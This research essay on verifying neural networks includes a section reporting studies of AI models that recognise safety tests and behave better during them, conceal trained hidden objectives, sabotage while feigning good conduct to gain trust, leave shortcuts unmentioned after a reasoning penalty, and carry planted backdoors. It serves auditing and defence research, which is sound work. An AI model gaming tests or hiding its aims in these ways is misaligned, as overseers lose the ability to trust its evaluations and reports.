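Libraries stay near the top of this table because a proof can deal with most functions one at a time. Nobody knows where a large language model belongs, and different properties of the same model may belong in different rows.

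Lines are also an awkward unit for networks. If a model of the same design had ten times as many weights, the general argument in a compact proof might stay the same length while the calculation on the weights became much longer. Counting the steps in the calculation, as Gross and colleagues did, gives a better idea of the difficulty.

### What AI provers could do for networks now

AI provers could help first by proving that the verifiers themselves are correct. Most "proved" verdicts in the annual competition still depend on a large program having no bugs. Proving a verifier correct is ordinary software verification with an unusually clear specification, which is that the property must hold whenever the program answers "proved". Each verifier would need only one such proof, which would cover all its later verdicts.

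Provers that work on machine code could also account for the difference between real numbers and the rounded arithmetic computers use. The software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tried mostly failed at this. Compiled code fixes the order of the operations, and a proof about it accounts for rounding if the processor model includes floating-point arithmetic. The theorem would then be about the computation that actually runs, at least on that processor.

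None of this would tighten a loose bound. It would make existing guarantees more trustworthy, but it wouldn't extend them to larger networks or more interesting properties. For that, an AI prover would have to work on the weights themselves, and nobody appears to have published a serious attempt. The closest work in 2026 is Vibecheck, the competition entry whose code Claude wrote. It shows that AI can build a good verifier of the usual kind, but the verifier doesn't analyze a particular network to devise a new argument for it.

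Such an attempt would be easy to set up. Researchers could give an AI prover the weights of the models that pick the largest of four numbers, without the explanation that Gross and colleagues worked out by hand. A prover that matched their best short proof unaided would have done the part of the work that now requires a researcher. Researchers could then try models that compare eight numbers, which have 16.8 million times as many possible inputs, and then deeper models. If the work grew roughly in proportion to model size while the bounds stayed useful, the case for treating networks as ordinary legacy code would be much stronger.

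A failure would be harder to interpret, because the next prover might succeed. Researchers could learn more from it by also testing the prover on networks whose weights they had set by hand to carry out a known method for the same task. If the prover succeeded on these but failed on the trained networks, that would point to the trained networks' lack of a design as the cause. If it failed on both, that would suggest the problem lies in the arithmetic of networks generally.

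The same experiment could be run on software, because programmers sometimes deliberately scramble a program so that it does the same job but nobody can follow how. If AI provers could still show that scrambled libraries never crash, designed structure would matter less than it seems to. If the proofs became impossibly long, proofs about neural networks might be too, since networks never had a designed structure.

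## Can a trained network hide behaviour from inspection?

Old software can contain deliberately planted faults, and it can cheat in tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that recognised official emissions tests and used the pollution controls fully only during them. Programmers had written that behaviour, so anyone who managed to read the code could find it. But a language model might acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and its weights contain no line of code that an investigator could point to.

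### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. cheema distinguishes this from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Evaluation awareness causes auditors trouble only if it changes the model's behaviour. A model that behaves better because it has recognised a test will look safer than it is. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because training might have rewarded good conduct most often in situations that look like tests.

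There is plenty of evidence that models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for obscure facts, worked out that it was taking a benchmark and decrypted the answers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often detect tests too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) adds in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

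It is much less clear how far recognising a test changes what models do. Anthropic reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts linked test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 using evidence from the model's internals, and a score of 6 or more counts as a link. But the choice could have been better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Models don't necessarily behave better when they think nothing is real. Mythos 5 attacked real companies' systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated.

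Researchers can measure the effect of test awareness by suppressing the internal activity associated with it and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, the model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its tendency to deceive people or seek power changed little. Its normal results on misuse may therefore have made it look somewhat safer than it was, although suppressing activity inside a network can also have side effects.

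*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice stated in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also measures how a model reacts to being told it is being tested, which may differ from how it reacts when it only suspects a test.

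Still, an auditor who saw only the 7% would underestimate the cheating by a factor of about five. Running more tests of the same kind would give a more precise figure for test behaviour, but not one closer to 34%.

A network can normally detect a test only from its input, so auditors can try to make test inputs indistinguishable from real ones. This is fairly easy for conversations, because auditors can reuse real ones. Agents are harder to test this way, because an untested model could damage real infrastructure. Auditors have to build a convincing imitation instead, and AIAIAI.FYI points out that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal it.

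### Auditing models with a known secret

Nobody knows what an ordinary model might be hiding, so researchers train models to hide something specific and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and concealed this. Anthropic later used methods from this exercise in audits of its products.

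Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and released it for others to study. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 quirks that reward models supposedly favour, such as unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations at the end of an answer. They then rewarded it for showing most of these quirks but held five back. The model began to show those five too, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of habits.

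Finally, the researchers trained the model not to admit any of this. Before this stage, an automated interviewer had often got the model to confess, but afterwards it almost never succeeded, even when they told the interviewer the secret. Two other techniques, which have the model continue a text in a voice other than the assistant's, also failed. On Anthropic's original model, these techniques had revealed information about the quirks in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

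Examining the model's internals revealed more. Sheshadri and colleagues found one pattern of activity that appeared when the model used many quite different quirks, which suggests the model represented them as related. But the pattern also appeared with chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew the model's hidden objective when they began looking. They didn't run a new exercise with human teams, so they can't say whether the pattern would have helped a team that had to work out the objective itself.

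*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic also gave its original challenge to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The investigator uncovered the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts under standard settings. To test such investigators more broadly, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models don't reveal when asked.

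Auditors have done better against models that don't conceal their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

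The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage when summarising individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it averaged thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human found the sabotage by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

In one transcript, an employee tried to pressure a saboteur into deploying a model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, after writing in its reasoning that this might be a test and that refusing could earn it the trust and autonomy to do more damage later. An auditor who looked only at its actions would have counted this as good behaviour. The auditor could catch the saboteur because nobody had trained it to keep such motives out of its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues list concealment and test awareness as conditions still to try.

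### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Developers can lose this kind of evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task. The penalty was meant to discourage the shortcuts themselves, but it also affected the model's written reasoning. Google didn't use the run for any production model.

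Language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, which on its own would suggest that the penalty had worked. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also examined the solutions. Signs of shortcuts in them rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training the figures work out roughly as follows:

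| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

An auditor who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a small improvement, even though total shortcuts had risen by a quarter and unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the same report on a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

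Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A programmer who deletes a program's error messages also gets a cleaner log without fixing anything, but knows why the log is cleaner. A network's developers may not know, because they specify only what to reward and training finds the changes. Evidence from inside a network could become misleading in the same way if developers used it to decide what to reward. An auditor therefore needs to know which signals developers have trained a model against, as well as what those signals now show.

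### Backdoors that a buyer cannot detect

A company that buys a finished model may be dealing with a seller who wants to hide something. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can deliver a classifier with a backdoor that the buyer has no practical way of detecting. Anyone with the secret key can get the output they want by slightly changing any input.

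If the buyer can only submit inputs and read outputs, the theorem applies to any classifier. Provided that secure digital signatures exist, the buyer can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. If the buyer also has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only certain simple classifiers, including ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. These proofs assume that no fast algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

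These results concern sabotage and give no reason to think that honest training produces such backdoors by accident. The proofs that cover a buyer with full access do not extend to today's language models.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on its own records. But the company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants a tiny change to the amount they request that guarantees approval. The accuracy check would not reveal this. The bank could train the classifier a little further to try to disrupt any backdoor, but some survive this. It could also demand proof that the company had followed an agreed training procedure, using random choices the bank could trust. That would help if the company supplied only computing power, but would be much harder to arrange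 if the bank also relied on the company's expertise. A buyer who receives only a finished model therefore has to trust the seller or limit the damage the model can do. Access to the weights allows a more thorough inspection, but even complete access doesn't always reveal a backdoor.

The buyer is better off if the secret rule for what counts as a trigger reached the network only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover such a rule, because the defender can run the same training procedure that learned it. An attacker can't use labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and unrecoverable. The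 theorem doesn't cover the backdoors from 2022 because they don't enter through labels. The defender also needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and getting them may be the hardest part.

Sometimes a buyer can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that this depends on the structure of the correct answers, whatever the attacker did to the network. Suppose the correct answer for a number *x* is always 3*x*, and a network gets this right except on one input in 1,000, some of which are secret triggers. The buyer can pick a random number *r*, ask the network about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtract the answers:

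3(*x* + *r*) − 3*r* = 3*x*

If the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, *x* + *r* is equally likely to be any number, so an attacker who chooses *x* has no control over what the network receives. Each of the two questions has a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong answer, so the result has at most a one in 500 chance of being wrong, even if *x* is a trigger. Multiplying by three doesn't require a network, and the method is hard to extend to tasks that do. It needs a known relation between the correct answers to different questions, and there is no obvious relation for tasks such as deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian or whether a summary of a lease is fair.

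### Would a proof escape these problems?

A valid proof about a network holds even if the network behaves well only in tests, because the proof doesn't depend on observing its behaviour. The weights are the same in tests and in real use, so if the network behaves differently, its input must have changed (or the computer's arithmetic, as with the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built). A theorem about every input covers those that look like tests and those that don't. It also rules out any backdoor that would make the network violate the specification. The properties that verifiers have proved of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks would hold even if a saboteur had trained the networks. So would a gatekeeper's guarantee, as in the water-tank example.

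But someone has to find the proof, and undetectable backdoors can make this impossible even for networks that don't have one. Suppose a training method normally produces robust classifiers but also allows an undetectable backdoor that makes a classifier fragile. A fast verifier could never prove a backdoored classifier robust, because it isn't. If the verifier could regularly prove clean classifiers robust, it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones, which no fast method can do if the backdoor is undetectable. So it must fail on nearly all the clean classifiers too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. A training method that produced a proof along with each network would avoid it.

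A proof about a general assistant would also need a specification, which nobody has, so auditors will have to keep relying on evidence that the model may affect. Developers could show how serious this problem is by running the same audit with the model's test awareness suppressed, unchanged and increased, and publishing how often it misbehaved in each case. If the rates stayed close together over several generations of models, it would matter much less than it now seems to whether models recognise tests.

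Researchers could also repeat the exercise by Treutlein and colleagues with saboteurs that hide their aims and recognise tests. The auditors shouldn't know how many saboteurs there are, and they should lose points for accusing harmless models, or they could win by accusing every model. A good score would still show only that auditors can find the kinds of secret that researchers know how to train into a model. Experiments can't settle the question about backdoors in the same way, because a failed search could mean either that there is no backdoor or that it is undetectable. Settling that question requires a theorem about whether the 2022 result for buyers with full access extends to transformers trained by the usual methods.

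## Can networks be trained to be easier to verify?

Until AI made quick rewrites like Bun's possible, the owners of old software could rarely redesign it to suit a proof. A network's developers have the training program and usually the data, so they can retrain the network and reward it for being easy to verify. They are more like the seL4 team, who could change their code to suit the proof.

### Putting the bound into the training loss

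Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. Certified training calculates the loss from what a verifier can prove:

1. Take a training image and the region of permitted changes around it.
2. Send the whole region through the network with interval bounds, which give a lower and an upper limit for each label's score.
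3. Assume the worst: the correct label gets its lower limit and every other label its upper limit.
4. Calculate the loss from these scores.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce it.

Developers usually start with a very small region and widen it as training proceeds.

A small example shows how certified training affects the weights. Suppose a network receives a number *x* between 0 and 1, computes *ax* in one unit and *bx* in another, and outputs *ax* − *bx*. The output is *x* whether *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 or *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the ordinary training loss is the same for both versions. But interval bounds treat the two units as independent, which gives an output range of −2 to 3 for the first version and 0 to 1 for the second. Certified training therefore favours the second.

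The loss of accuracy probably comes from the same pressure, because some useful calculations rely on large terms that cancel. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured this loss with pairs of networks of the same design. They trained the first of each pair on deliberately altered images, which makes a network hard to fool but doesn't make it easy to verify. The second learned to imitate the first while also keeping its interval bounds tight:

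| Images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network | Proved robust, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 of full brightness | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Colour photographs, 200 classes | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

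The verifier could not prove the first networks robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Yet in the second row, the first network withstood a standard set of attacks on 72% of images, so it may well have been robust on many of them even though nobody could prove it. Making the network easier to verify raised its share of wrong answers from about 11% to 21%. The total loss of accuracy is probably larger, because training on altered images also tends to reduce accuracy.

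Some newer networks do better. Ladner and colleagues list one for the second row's task that is 83.54% accurate and was proved robust on 66.04% of images. They also list a wider version that is more accurate (85.37%) but was proved robust on fewer images (60.28%). The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the wider network's images, so even certified training doesn't always make verification quick.

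There has been much less progress on larger changes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, carefully retuned several methods for changes of up to 8/255. After retuning, 35.35% of images could be proved robust with the original 2019 interval method and 35.27% with a 2024 successor, though the successor was about three points more accurate. They also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the images they use for the final test, which makes published results look better than they should.

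Another approach builds the guarantee into the network's design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that can rotate or shift their input but never stretch it. This limits how quickly the scores can change as the input changes, so if the top score leads by enough, small changes to the input can't change the label. The verifier that Murray examined relies on the same reasoning. Checking the lead takes little more computation than running the network once.

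Hu and colleagues scaled this design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest network classified 57.0% of images correctly and was provably robust on 41.2%. Both figures rose with network size, so larger networks need not be harder to verify. But ordinary networks have exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet for years, and the guarantee covers only very small changes. If every value in a 224-by-224-pixel picture changes by the same amount, the guarantee covers a change of only about a tenth of one brightness level out of 255.

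### Training a second network to find the invariant

A controller has to stay safe over many steps, and proving that it does usually requires an invariant. For the water tank, the safety limit itself was an invariant, but safety limits often aren't.

Suppose a trolley rolls towards a wall. It is *d* metres away and moves at *v* metres per second. Once a second, the controller changes the speed by an amount *u* between −1 and 1, without ever making it negative, and the trolley then moves at the new speed for a second:

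*v*′ = *v* + *u*

*d*′ = *d* − *v*′

The requirement is *d* ≥ 0. A trolley 3 metres from the wall at 5 metres per second meets it for now, but will crash even if it brakes fully. The controller therefore has to keep to a smaller set of states, from which it can always stay safe. One such set contains every state where *c* ≥ 0, with

*c* = *d* − *v*²/2

The function *c* is a safety certificate if it passes two checks. First, every state with *c* ≥ 0 must be safe, which holds here because *v*²/2 is never negative. Second, the controller's next action from every such state must lead to another state with *c* ≥ 0. A trolley that starts with *c* ≥ 0 will then never hit the wall, even though the second check covers only one step at a time.

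At *d* = 10 and *v* = 4, *c* is 2. If the controller brakes fully, the trolley moves to *d* = 7 and *v* = 3, and *c* rises to 2.5. If it keeps the same speed, *c* falls to −2 and the check fails. The trolley could still brake and stop exactly at the wall, so a certificate can reject a controller that would never crash.

A person can find this formula for a trolley, but for harder systems researchers train a second network, called a neural certificate, to compute *c*. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) explains that training alone often produces certificates that are too cautious or impossible to prove. Researchers therefore run a verifier after training, add any counterexamples it finds to the training data, and retrain until none exist. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*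 (2026) describes training the controller together with a related kind of certificate, used for tasks such as following a moving target.

Here, training produces a candidate invariant and a verifier checks it, so the method replaces the kind of human work that dominated the first stage of the seL4 proof. But the method still needs a model of the system, and so far the systems are small. The 2026 verification competition included nine control tasks of this kind, each with a state described by two to six numbers. If a verifier divided the range of each number into ten parts, a state of six numbers would give a million boxes to check, and a state of twenty would give 10²⁰.

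### A proof with every answer

A model can also learn to prove its individual answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model self-proving. The model gives an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a verifier, a short program that people have written and proved reliable. The verifier may send the model questions before accepting or rejecting the answer.

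Their example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, −1 and 3, for which

48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6

The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 48 and 18. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. The verifier would reject a wrong answer for any pair of whole numbers.

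Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000. One that gave only answers was right 99.8% of the time. Another, trained on example proofs and the intermediate steps for finding them, was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.0% of the time. A model trained on proofs without the intermediate steps proved its answer only 60.3% of the time.

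On 1,000 questions, the ordinary model would make about two mistakes, and the user wouldn't know which answers were wrong. The self-proving model would get about 14 wrong and fail to prove another 26 that it got right, but the verifier would reject all 40. The user could rely on the other 960.

This guarantee is about the verifier rather than the model. The verifier rejects wrong answers to every question, whichever model produced them, so the guarantee still holds if the model is retrained or has a backdoor. But the model may fail to prove its next answer. Its 96% success rate is an average over one kind of question and could be much lower for another. A theorem about an aircraft controller, by contrast, can show that every output will be acceptable, which matters when there is no time to ask for another.

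The method also requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Interactive proofs can in theory cover a huge range of mathematical problems, but nobody has an exact definition of a fair summary of a lease. If a person has to check the answer instead, the guarantee weakens because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

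### Networks built to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

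For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. These parts, or circuits, had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the model copies that information to where the text ends.

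Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, including in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers found this fault by understanding the circuit, without searching through millions of inputs.

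Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They hope to build one as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and use the results as a guide to larger ordinary models.

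Published follow-up work has studied small models more closely instead of building much larger ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. One of its main test cases was a sparse coding model from the OpenAI work.

Gao and colleagues tested their readable circuit by freezing the rest of the model and checking that the circuit still worked. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because it covers only the inputs they tried. Sparse models could still make proofs shorter. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues became weak because many small, unexplained errors added up, and a weight of exactly zero adds no error. Researchers could test this with little compute by training sparse versions of the models that pick the largest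 of four numbers, then comparing the shortest useful proofs for the sparse and original models.

### Repair by retraining

When a bug causes a proof about code to fail, an engineer can usually trace the failure to a particular line and fix it, as with a missing length check in the file reader.

A failed proof about a network may reveal an input that the network gets wrong, but there is no line of code to fix. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, noted that it may not be clear whether the fault lies in the model or in its training data. The usual remedy is more training, which can change much more than the faulty answer. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w* = 2, and outputs *wx*. If the answer for *x* = 3 should be 9, training can correct it by raising *w* to 3, but this also changes the answer for every other input except 0. In a large network,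 training can more easily change one answer without changing others, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Engineers also have to run the verifier again after each repair, which can take a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify one method's networks for small colour photographs. Cutting the time limit for each image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 208 hours without changing their conclusions.

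Retraining works well for neural certificates because the verifier rechecks both conditions for every state after each round. If training fixes one state and breaks another, the next check finds the new failure. No such check exists for most of what people want from a general assistant, so retraining one can have side effects like those of Google's penalty for shortcuts. Retraining therefore gives networks an advantage over old code mainly where engineers can state everything the repair must preserve.

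### Would developers pay for it?

Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on the application. A bank or a laboratory might give up about one percentage point of accuracy for a calculator that flags its own mistakes. The maker of a photo app would probably not accept twice as many errors in return for guarantees about tiny changes to pixels. Sparsity is too expensive for a leading language model. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost at least $10 billion, and would also be far more expensive to run. Hatfield-Dodds's point about explicit programs applies here too, because people will keep using whatever performs better. A legal requirement could change this, because competitors would have to accept the same trade-off.

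Developers could also accept the trade-offs of verifiability in only a small part of a system. Ladner and colleagues suggest that a verified classifier could screen the inputs to a larger language model. The competition's small sentence classifiers are meant for tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Their makers had trained them to withstand rewording, yet the winning verifier still refuted more than half of the properties. Even a small filter is therefore not easy to get right, but retraining it takes very little compute.

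To find out whether verifiable models need less extra computation as they get larger, researchers could train pairs of language models, one ordinary and one designed for verification, with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. They would measure how much more computation the verifiable model needs to match the ordinary one on the same tasks. They should choose in advance which theorem to prove and require it to cover the same share of inputs at every size, because otherwise they could reduce the extra computation by proving less. The theorem should also be about something users want, such as a coding model never suggesting a command that deletes files outside the user's project.

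If a verifiable model needed only twice as much computation as an ordinary one at 10 billion parameters, and the factor had been falling, many developers of high-risk systems could practically use it. If it needed 100 times as much at every size, verifiable models would probably remain research tools and small components. *LipNeXt* is the closest existing experiment for images, but it compares only networks designed for certification, so it doesn't measure how much less computation an ordinary network would need for the same accuracy.
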